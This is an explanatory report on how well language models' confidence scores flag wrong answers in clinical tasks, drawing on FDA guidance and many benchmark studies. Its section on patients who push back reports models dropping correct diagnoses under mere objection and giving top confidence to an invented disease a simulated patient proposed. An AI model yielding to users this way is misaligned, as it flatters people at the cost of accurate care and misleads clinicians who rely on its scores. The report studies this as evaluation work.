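In the United States, the FDA's rules for medical devices don't apply to all medical software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains four legal criteria that software must meet to fall outside the definition of a device:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
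3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A language model that reads a written radiology report could meet these criteria, but one that reads the X-ray itself could not. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends explaining the software's purpose, inputs, development and validation in plain language. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, such as missing or unexpected data. These details resemble the individual statements that a reader can check, and the FDA doesn't ask for a probability.

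One of the FDA's examples shows why a confidence score would not be sufficient. A program uses an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the doctor can't see which information it used, whether its developers tested it on independent data, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A confidence score of 92% would not give the doctor any of this information.

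The FDA also doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Software that raises an alert for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device, and so, probably, would be software that raises an urgent alert about the invented patient's suspected pulmonary embolism. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained exactly which decisions count as time-critical.

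Uncertainty matters most directly when software offers a single diagnosis. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example is software that lists possible diagnoses but may give only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA doesn't specify in its guidance how improbable they must be or how a developer should establish it. A confidence score alone couldn't show that the alternatives are improbable enough, because different methods can give the same diagnosis very different scores.

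A more basic weakness of the fourth criterion is that a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation may not review it well. The FDA uses automation bias to justify excluding urgent decisions, but the physicians who followed CORA's misleading citations were answering exam-style questions, not treating emergencies.

#### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* to collect comments. The agency states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. A summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), describes a framework that would grade risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output.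 The model's confidence isn't a factor, so a system that acts alone on decisions where an error would be dangerous would still be high-risk even if the model's confidence is high.

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is also considering competence tests inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if strong monitoring followed. That would bring useful tools to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk, and as the breast-screening example shows, monitoring can take a long time to reveal harm. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to updates to a language model that another company supplies. Such an update could make existing thresholds or recalibration for confidence scores unreliable.

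For now, hospitals can't count on the FDA to have checked generative AI tools. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to suggest diagnoses therefore has to organize its own testing and monitoring.

#### TRIPOD-LLM

Reporting standards can help hospitals judge the evidence that developers give them. TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is a guideline for reporting studies that use large language models. Tang and Chen list it among the standards that make the reporting of calibration and uncertainty explicit.

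The guideline applies to what researchers write about a study, not to what a product shows its users. Researchers could follow it while reporting that their model is badly calibrated, and a developer could then sell a version that displays no confidence score. A well-reported study still lets a hospital see which patients the researchers included and how they measured errors, which it needs to know before deciding what to test on its own records.

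## Do the scores separate right answers from wrong ones?

Selective review and statistical thresholds both depend on wrong answers scoring lower than right ones. The evidence comes mainly from exam questions and written cases that contain the information needed to answer them. Most scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance in these tests, but a model's stated confidence has often been much less useful than its token probabilities or the agreement among its answers across repeated runs.

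### Stated confidence

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from medical licensing exams and two rewordings of each, 1,965 in total. Each model had to divide 100% among the four options. The paper reports that average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers, although its table gives 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-7B's confidence was slightly higher when it was wrong.

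These gaps are also small compared with the spread of the scores. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 64.4% on right answers and 59.0% on wrong ones, with standard deviations of 16 and 14 points. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, the AUROC would be about 0.60, meaning that in about 40% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one would score higher. The less accurate models also tended to state higher confidence. Qwen2-7B averaged about 75% confidence with 46% accuracy, while GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence with 74% accuracy.

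Tests of other tasks and models have found similar problems. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, which tested whether models could recognize a blocked heart artery from an electrical tracing, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant link between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5. But the reported p-values imply that each model answered only about 100 questions, so the test could easily have missed a weak link.

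Boie and colleagues asked each model 2,000 questions, enough for a much better test, but they report accuracy and calibration without AUROC. GPT-5 was right 91.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.063. As with the constant score in the earlier example, neither figure shows whether the model gave its wrong answers lower scores than its right ones.

### Token probabilities and sampling agreement

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared two scores for the same answers. Nine models from 2024 each answered 2,522 US medical exam questions with a letter and a stated confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the token probability of the letter. It ranked answers better than stated confidence for all nine models, including these five:

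| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

At the threshold that best separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones, 98% of the answers above it were right, compared with 66% of those below. Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new questions. GPT-4o's threshold rounds to 100%, so a screen that showed whole percentages could display "100%" for answers on both sides of it.

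*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) also found that, for questions about medical images, the probability of the answer label was among the best scores at ranking right answers above wrong ones in 11 of 12 models. It was also among the worst calibrated scores for several of them, though recalibration can often fix this.

Testoni and Calixto seem to contradict this. They tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties and found that token probabilities ranked answers poorly, while semantic entropy over ten runs did well. The results probably differ because the researchers used different tokens. Testoni and Calixto had the models write out an answer and averaged the probabilities of all its tokens, most of which have little to do with the choice of option. Bentegeac and colleagues used only the probability of the answer letter. When they used the probability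 of the whole response instead, Llama 3.1-70B's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

Token probability is therefore most useful when the model's decision is expressed in one identifiable token. Sampling agreement has better support for free-text diagnoses, which may not have such a token. Testoni and Calixto cite earlier research on GPT-4-era models in which sampling agreement was also best at ranking open-ended diagnoses and treatments.

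When a model writes out its reasoning, the text offers a signal that takes less computation. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, questions and uses of the word "Wait" in the reasoning. They fitted a simple formula to these counts on 40% of the data and tested it on the rest. For two reasoning models, the formula separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well with one run as semantic entropy did with ten. Answers with longer reasoning were wrong more often. However, the method brought little improvement for one of the models on the less common specialties.

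### Differences between models and specialties

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have scores that separate its answers better. The table shows some of Testoni and Calixto's results for semantic entropy at the more random of two sampling settings:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 84% | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 77% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
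| Mistral-7B | 47% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.87 | 0.10 |

Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, was wrong more often than right, yet its scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as those of Llama-3.1-70B. At the less random setting, it had the highest AUROC of all ten models. This is probably because many of its errors were guesses that changed from run to run, which semantic entropy detects easily. A hospital would still have to review most of the model's answers because so many are wrong.

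The AUROC also varied by subject. For GPT-4.1, it was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. Chance could explain much of this difference, because GPT-4.1 made only about 15 errors among the 145 questions in each specialty, and an AUROC based on so few errors can easily be off by 0.1.

On speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Its accuracy was 31%, compared with at least 87% in every other subject, and all ten open models also had accuracies close to the 25% expected from guessing. A faulty answer key could explain these results, in which case no score could separate the answers marked right from those marked wrong.

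The scores generally separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the types of question where the models made more errors. Questions about procedures were the hardest. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, answered more of them correctly than any other model, but its scores were the worst at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Boie and colleagues found that calibration also varied by specialty, with average ECE ranging from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. They used 100 questions per specialty.

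If scores only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones, even the highest-scoring answers can be unsafe to accept. When Mariya scored answers by the probability of the chosen option, Qwen2.5's AUROC was 0.74 on English questions and 0.65 on Arabic ones. Jais's was about 0.60 on both. Of the highest-scoring fifth of Jais's answers, 43% were wrong in English and 53% in Arabic. The English and Arabic sets contain different questions, so these results can't isolate the effect of language.

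### Why a hybrid score worked on ultrasound cases

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, by Taewon Han and colleagues, compared scores on 94 quiz cases. Each of four models answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The hybrid score multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence stated in those runs, and takes the highest result:

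$$T=\max_k\left(\frac{n_k}{n}\,\bar{q}_k\right)$$

Here $n_k$ of the $n$ runs chose answer $k$, with average stated confidence $\bar{q}_k$. If 12 of 20 runs chose one diagnosis with an average confidence of 0.80, and the other eight chose a second diagnosis with an average confidence of 0.90, the two products would be 0.48 and 0.36, and the hybrid score would be 0.48.

| Model | AUROC, confidence stated in first run | AUROC, share of runs with the most common answer | AUROC, hybrid |
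|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The hybrid was the only score with a statistically significant link to accuracy in all four models, but that doesn't prove it was better than the others. Its 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o was 0.51 to 0.75, which overlaps heavily with the interval for agreement alone. For Claude, the first stated confidence did slightly better than the hybrid. Han and colleagues also devised the hybrid formula after collecting the results, so it may fit these 94 cases better than new ones.

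In the BLURB study, by contrast, a hybrid had the worst average calibration of three methods. This may be because the two hybrids combine their scores differently. Han and colleagues' formula multiplies two numbers that are at most 1, so the result can't be higher than either of them, which corrects some overconfidence automatically. For GPT-5, the formula had an ECE of 0.098, compared with 0.206 for agreement alone. The BLURB hybrid started from the stated confidence and could raise it when the samples agreed, which makes an overconfident score worse.

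Lower scores alone wouldn't improve the ranking, but the hybrid can also break ties. When all 20 runs agree, agreement is 1 whether the model states 95% or 70%, while the hybrid gives 0.95 or 0.70. This helps only if stated confidence is somewhat informative, as it was for GPT-5 and Claude. Agreement was also easier to count in the ultrasound cases, which had a few fixed answers, than in extraction, where models can word the same disease name slightly differently. Researchers could test these explanations by applying both formulas to the same outputs.

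The hybrid is slow. Twenty runs of GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes per case. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs gave stable results, but those still took about 16 minutes.

### Errors that repeat

Sampling agreement and semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time, because such an error gets the same score as an answer that is always right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 850 right in every run, gives varying wrong answers to 100, and gives the same wrong answer every time to 50. If a hospital accepts only unanimous answers, it accepts 900, of which 50 (5.6%) are wrong. No stricter threshold is possible and more runs wouldn't help, so the hospital can't use this score to keep errors among accepted answers within a 5% limit unless it withholds everything. The AUROC is still 0.83, which would look good in a table of results.

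*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions designed to provoke repeated errors. Each contains familiar cues that suggest a standard answer, and a detail that rules it out. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which suggests a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%.

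Kim and colleagues ran every question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed, DeepSeek-R1 got eight wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs, got nine right in at least 11, and had mixed results on three. They didn't report whether the wrong runs chose the same option, so these counts don't directly measure how often the model's answers agreed. The questions are deliberately tricky and the models date from around the end of 2024, so these errors are probably much rarer in ordinary use.

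Comparing different models may not reveal such errors either. When asked a question about an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both claimed that staff could measure blood pressure on the forehead, which is impossible.

A method meant to make answers more reliable can raise confidence more than accuracy. The epilepsy study, *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, had eight older models reason through each of 1,269 seizure descriptions five times and kept the most typical set of estimates. This produced the 35% rise in average confidence, but GPT-4's F1 score rose only from 52.3% to 53.4%. Other models gained more, with a median improvement of about 10%. The confidence score reflects the spread of a single set of estimates, so its rise isn't direct evidence that the models repeated their errors.

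More recent models repeat errors too. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) ran 13 decision models three times on 1,273 exam questions. Like OmniMed-Jev, these models return probabilities instead of text. Each model gave the same answer in all three runs on 92% to 100% of the questions. No model was more than 89.1% accurate, so a model that never changed its answers must have given the same wrong answer three times on at least a tenth of the questions. Sampling agreement would have given all those wrong answers the highest score, although the option probabilities might still have helped identify some of them.

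### Reliability over repeated tries

Average accuracy doesn't show how bad an answer a user might get on an unlucky try. One way to measure this is to run each request $k$ times, keep only the worst result, and average over all $N$ requests:

$$W_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{1\le j\le k}s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the quality score of the $j$th answer to request $i$. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians, includes scoring based on the worst of several answers to the same request. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average performance, so a model that averages 60% would fall to 40%. It also reports that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year but remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context.

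$W_k$ cannot rise as the number of tries $k$ increases, so models need to be compared at the same $k$. It also understates the quality a single user can expect, because that user normally sees only one answer. But in a hospital with thousands of patients, some will get the bad answers.

Two models with the same accuracy can have very different worst-of-five results, meaning the share of questions they get right on all five tries. Suppose the first model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on every try. Its worst-of-five result would be only 59%. The second always gets the same 90% of questions right and the other 10% wrong, so its worst-of-five result is 90%. A majority vote over five runs would raise the first model's accuracy to about 99% (if its wrong answers were independent) but wouldn't help the second, even though the second looks more reliable by worst-of-five.

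As models become more consistent, users get fewer unusually bad answers, but oversight becomes more difficult because the remaining errors are harder to find by sampling. Han and colleagues saw signs of this in the ultrasound cases. Majority voting raised Claude's accuracy from 49% to 55% but did not improve that of Gemini 3 Pro, the most consistent of the four models. They suggest that Gemini's errors tended to repeat.

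### Whether newer models separate their errors better

Bentegeac and colleagues reported that the 2024 models that answered more questions correctly also had scores that better separated right answers from wrong ones. Later evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested several OpenAI models on 108 diagnostic trials. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 52 cases of joint and related diseases, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses.

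| Model | Test | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 108 trials | 94% | 6 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 108 trials | 94% | 6 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 108 trials | 96% | 4 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-nano | 108 trials | 71% | 31 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52 cases | 77% | 12 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52 cases | 63% | 19 | 0.88 |

GPT-6 Sol's result is encouraging because it comes from probabilities that the model wrote when prompted, and in Bentegeac and colleagues' test, no model's stated confidence had an AUROC above 0.70. But Sol made 12 errors, too few for a precise estimate, and its true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to nearly 1. The cases also differed from the 2024 exam questions, so the two results don't establish that newer models are better at stating their confidence. GPT-6 Luna, which returned its probabilities directly, was less accurate than Sol but separated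 its right and wrong answers just as well.

When a model makes few errors, it is hard to measure how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On 172 rheumatology exam questions, GPT-6 Sol disagreed with the answer key only once, on a question from 2011–2012 that several other models also answered differently from the key. One disagreement, which may be a fault in the key, can't show whether the model's confidence is useful. Freyer and colleagues found that the best text-generating model in their study scored 96.9%, but they collected confidence scores only for the less accurate decision models.

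A model's accuracy also affects how well a threshold appears to work. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, 9.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, only 1.3% are, although the score separates answers equally well in both cases. Freyer and colleagues found error rates of 1.7% to 12.8% among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, and part of that range must come from differences in accuracy.

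How often high-scoring answers are right also depends on the task. In Madrid-García and colleagues' study, Jev, one of the decision models, was right on 98.5% of the exam answers it scored at 0.90 or higher, but on 11 of 13 such answers for the diagnostic cases. GPT-6 Luna did better on those cases, with 21 of 22 right. Madrid-García and colleagues also cite an earlier medical benchmark in which Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol but didn't produce more answers that a user could accept at a given accuracy.

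Calibration results for other recent models are also hard to interpret. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, which covers blistering diseases of the mouth, reports an ECE of 0.251 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.083 for Gemini Pro 3, but almost equal Brier scores of 0.104 and 0.109. A Brier score as low as Claude's would be hard to achieve with severe overconfidence, so Claude was probably underconfident, which recalibration could largely correct.

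Newer models make fewer errors, so a hospital can often accept more of their answers at the same error rate. The evidence doesn't establish that their scores are better at identifying the remaining errors. Those errors may even be harder to find if the first to disappear are guesses that vary between runs.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would test several current models on recent hospital records that could not have been in their training data. It would test disease extraction and diagnosis separately. Clinicians who couldn't see the scores would decide which outputs were right, using later test results to check the diagnoses. They would also count the diseases that the models missed.

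The researchers would calculate stated confidence, token probability where available, agreement over ten runs and a hybrid score from the same set of outputs. They would fix the formulas in advance, then report AUROC, the error rate at several acceptance rates, and the share of errors that a model repeated in all ten runs.

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of cases. Estimating an AUROC of about 0.80 to within 0.03 takes roughly 200 errors per model. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, researchers would need to check about 4,000 of its outputs, or about 24,000 for separate estimates in six specialties. Bentegeac and colleagues had enough errors for GPT-4o, but the errors came from exam questions, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model.

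To choose between forms of oversight, hospitals would most need to know what share of errors get top scores. If nearly all errors scored low, hospitals could safely let scores decide which outputs people review. But if repeated runs all agreed and probabilities were near-certain for a third of errors, hospitals would have to find those errors another way, such as by checking the evidence or auditing accepted outputs.

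## Do the scores hold when information, patients or wording change?

Most tests of whether confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones use questions that include all the facts needed to answer them. In hospitals, records have gaps, patients dispute their diagnosis, and staff rewrite prompts. A useful score should fall when a change makes the answer less likely to be right, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant to the answer. In tests so far, most models' scores have not reliably done either.

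### Missing facts

*Knowing When to Abstain* tested the effect of missing facts with its benchmark, MedAbstain. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to delete key details from exam-style medical questions, and they also added an option to abstain. Each question came in four versions, with or without the key details and with or without the option to abstain. They measured uncertainty by the size of the conformal answer set, which grows as a model becomes less confident.

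Averaged over the models, deleting the key details changed uncertainty much less than adding the option to abstain. A model could remain almost as confident as before even when the fact that determined the answer was missing. The effect of the option is harder to interpret, because a fifth option increases the maximum size of the set and takes some probability from the other four. Adding an ordinary wrong answer instead would have shown how much of the increase came from the chance to abstain.

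Human annotators checked a sample of the questions with missing details and judged that models should abstain on 77.6% of them. Models abstained on only 13.2% of those, although 71.4% of their abstentions were appropriate. These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, where 38 called for abstention and models abstained on seven, five of them appropriately. With so few questions, the true rate of abstention when it is called for could be anywhere from about 4% to 28%, but even 28% would mean that models answered most of the questions they should have declined. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models slightly reduced abstention.

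Newer models may do better in open conversation, but the result depends on who judges the replies. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reply to the shortened versions. A reply counted as good if it acknowledged the missing information, asked a question or avoided a definite conclusion. In a sample of 50 replies, four language models acting as judges approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%.

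For 28 of these replies, Afrasyab judged that the cut had removed information needed for a clinical decision. The model judges approved 79% of them on average, but a three-physician panel that included Afrasyab approved only 50% by majority. Most of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, which made it obvious that something was missing. The models may do worse when the gap is harder to see, as when a record lacks a kidney test.

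For some tasks, software can deal with missing facts without relying on the model's confidence at all. *Unknown is not normal* does this for clinical risk scores, which add up points for a patient's findings. Rules work out the lowest and highest scores that the known findings allow, and ask the clinician about a missing finding only if it could change the result. In a simulation with perfect extraction, the researchers increased the rate of missing findings from 10% to 50%:

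| How the software handles missing findings | Accuracy, 10% missing | Accuracy, 50% missing | Questions per case, 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats nearly all of them as normal | 96.4% | 82.4% | 0.5 |
| Asks only if the answer could matter | 99.9% | 99.4% | 2.2 |
| Asks about all of them | 99.9% | 99.4% | 3.3 |

This works because a risk score has a fixed formula. Most diagnoses have no such formula, so the software would need another way to tell which missing facts matter.

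### When no listed answer is right

Several studies remove the right answer from the options but leave the patient's details unchanged. The model then has to detect that none of the remaining answers fits. This matters for hospitals that give a model a fixed list of codes or diagnoses, because the list may be incomplete.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the right answer to 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They compared each model's average stated confidence before and after:

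| Model | Confidence, right answer listed | Confidence, right answer removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose a wrong answer with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 37% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 24% | 76% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell further. A rule that sent every answer with a confidence score of 0.8 or lower to a person would have caught about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers and only 31% of GPT-4o's. A hospital that compared the models by abstention alone would have picked GPT-4o, whose errors were harder to catch this way.

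Llama's stated confidence rose when the right answer was no longer among the options, but its token probability for the chosen option averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected from a random four-way guess. GPT-4o's token probabilities averaged 0.88, so they would not have revealed the problem.

The abstention rates probably make the models look worse than they are. The question still contains everything needed to work out the answer, so the option "insufficient information" isn't quite true, and a model that recognizes the disease has some reason to reject it.

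*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording matters by giving 17 models questions with the right answer removed. Each question offered one alternative to the wrong answers, worded as "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On difficult real cases published in a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose the alternative more than half the time when it was worded "None of the Above", 25% of the time for "I don't know" and 20% for "I need assistance". These cases listed three wrong answers, so a random pick would have chosen the alternative 25% of the time.

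Some of this drop may be reasonable, since a model that can tell that all the listed diagnoses are wrong does know something. But a model that didn't abstain had to choose a wrong diagnosis. Each extra wrong answer on the list also reduced GPT-5.2's abstention rate three to four times as much as it reduced the model's accuracy on questions that included the right answer. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their abstention tended to improve less.

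*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) went further and hid the question itself. The models had an option to abstain, presented as a safety-critical decision, but rarely chose it. Medical knowledge can't justify their answers, because they hadn't been shown the question.

A prompt can also hint that a model should abstain. In a separate multiple-choice test, Afrasyab told the models that one option might say the right answer wasn't listed or the information was insufficient, and to choose that option if it fitted best. Afrasyab regards this as close to a best case, so abstention rates measured this way may be higher than in ordinary use. A hospital therefore has to measure abstention with the exact prompt and answer options it will use.

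### Patients who push back

A patient who says "I don't think that's right" has added no medical facts, so the model's diagnosis and confidence should stay the same. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 1,391 cases. Each model listed five possible diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Another language model then played the patient and replied three times without mentioning any new symptoms or test results.

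When the patient insisted on a wrong condition, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations. They adopted the patient's suggestion in 23.2%, and the remaining changes were to a third diagnosis.

The confidence ratings gave little warning, because every model rated its leading diagnosis 4 or 5 in at least 95% of conversations. The next table shows how often four of the models abandoned a diagnosis that they had first rated 5:

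| Model | Patient asks only practical questions | Patient objects but names no alternative | Patient insists on a wrong cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 62% | 30% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 94% | 66% |

One possible explanation is that the rating scale is too coarse, so Manoranjan and colleagues also used token probabilities to measure internal certainty in six open models. The stated ratings varied little with this certainty, averaging 4.9 for the most certain fifth of diagnoses and 4.6 for the least certain fifth.

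Models were less likely to abandon a diagnosis when their internal certainty was high, but they still often did. When the patient objected without naming an alternative, models abandoned 46% of their most certain diagnoses and 75% of their least certain ones. When the patient named a wrong cause, they abandoned 41% and 49%, respectively. Replacing stated confidence with token probabilities would therefore not solve the problem.

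A model can also shift its confidence to the new diagnosis. In one example, a glass worker had typical signs of silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, and Gemma-3-27B gave that diagnosis the top confidence rating of 5. The patient then suggested "Vorliera syndrome", which the researchers had invented. The model put it first with a rating of 4, then raised the rating to 5 and lowered silicosis to 2. A doctor who saw only the final answer would have seen top confidence in a disease that doesn't exist. Newer models did much better. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations.

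The patients were simulated, and the researchers switched off the models' optional reasoning modes, so the rates could differ in practice. As a simple safeguard, software could save the diagnosis and score from before the objection and flag any later change that follows no new clinical fact. For eight of the nine models, at least 70% of the changes came after the first objection, so the software would need to save these from the first answer.

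### Changes in wording

Confidence should also stay the same when only the wording of the request changes. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to their questions, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-4o's average confidence hardly changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. The warning removed no facts and GPT-4o's accuracy went from 78% to 80%, so the warning was no reason for confidence to fall further, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues count the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty. GPT-4o was overconfident with or without the warning.

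Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured the effect of wording on five kinds of score. They used nine older models, including GPT-4o, and 4,000 general-knowledge questions. They asked for answers in ten ways and for stated confidence in seven, and calculated robustness as

$$R=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SD}_j(c_{ij})$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the confidence in the answer to question $i$ under wording $j$, and SD is the standard deviation over the wordings. A value of 1 means wording has no effect.

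Stated confidence was the least robust. For one GPT-4o answer, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on how the researchers asked for it. P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when it judges its own answer, had the best AUROC of the five scores, but it ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 for the same answer. Xia and colleagues chose this answer to illustrate the problem, so typical changes are probably smaller. Some wordings asked for phrases such as "almost no chance", which the researchers converted to numbers, and the conversion may account for part of the range.

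Robustness alone isn't enough, since a score that is always 0.75 would be perfectly robust. Xia and colleagues also checked whether scores change when the answer's meaning changes. For a question whose right answer was "ovary", GPT-4o's stated confidence was 0.90 for that answer and 0.95 for an answer naming the fallopian tubes. The P(True) score was 1.00 for the first answer and 0.00 for the second.

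No score did well on both tests. Token probabilities after Platt scaling were robust, but they differed less between different answers than random numbers would. Both results probably occurred because Platt scaling compressed scores into a narrow range, as it did in the published examples. Compression reduces both the effect of wording and the difference between right and wrong answers. It doesn't change which answer scores higher, so the robustness figure overstates the stability a hospital gains from using such scores.

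The study did not include medical questions or sampling agreement. Still, if rewording a prompt can move a score across the review threshold, hospitals should settle the wording of their prompts before choosing a threshold and retest it whenever they edit the prompts.

### Patients with rarer conditions

A threshold can work well for most patients and fail for those who have the disease. Suppose a model gives 900 patients a 2% chance of having a rare disease, and 18 of them have it. It gives another 100 patients a 32% chance, and 32 of them have it. These estimates are perfectly calibrated.

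The model answers "absent" for everyone, with 98% confidence for the first group and 68% for the second. If the hospital accepts answers with at least 95% confidence, it accepts the first 900 and sends the other 100 to a doctor. Only 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, but those errors miss 18 of the 50 patients who have the condition, and no doctor reviews their cases.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found a similar pattern on real data. They used conventional neural networks, not language models, to predict 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. One model's average ECE was only 2 percentage points, but when calculated separately by outcome, it was 49 points for patients who had the condition and 9 for those who didn't.

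They interpret the 49 points as severe miscalibration, but the figure can't establish that because they grouped patients by whether they had the condition, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. The model in the invented example is perfectly calibrated, yet it gave the 50 patients with the condition an average chance of 21%, so the same method would report an error of 79 points. A large value does show that the model gave low probabilities to many patients who had the condition. That is dangerous, but recalibration doesn't fix it, because the model is failing to distinguish patients with the condition from those without it.

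Their other results fit this reading. AUROC was 0.739 when the model kept every case but averaged 0.705 over the range of thresholds for withholding the least certain predictions, even though withholding them should have made the rest more reliable. Temperature scaling did not change this average. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised it to 0.764, but the overall ECE rose to 5 points and the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

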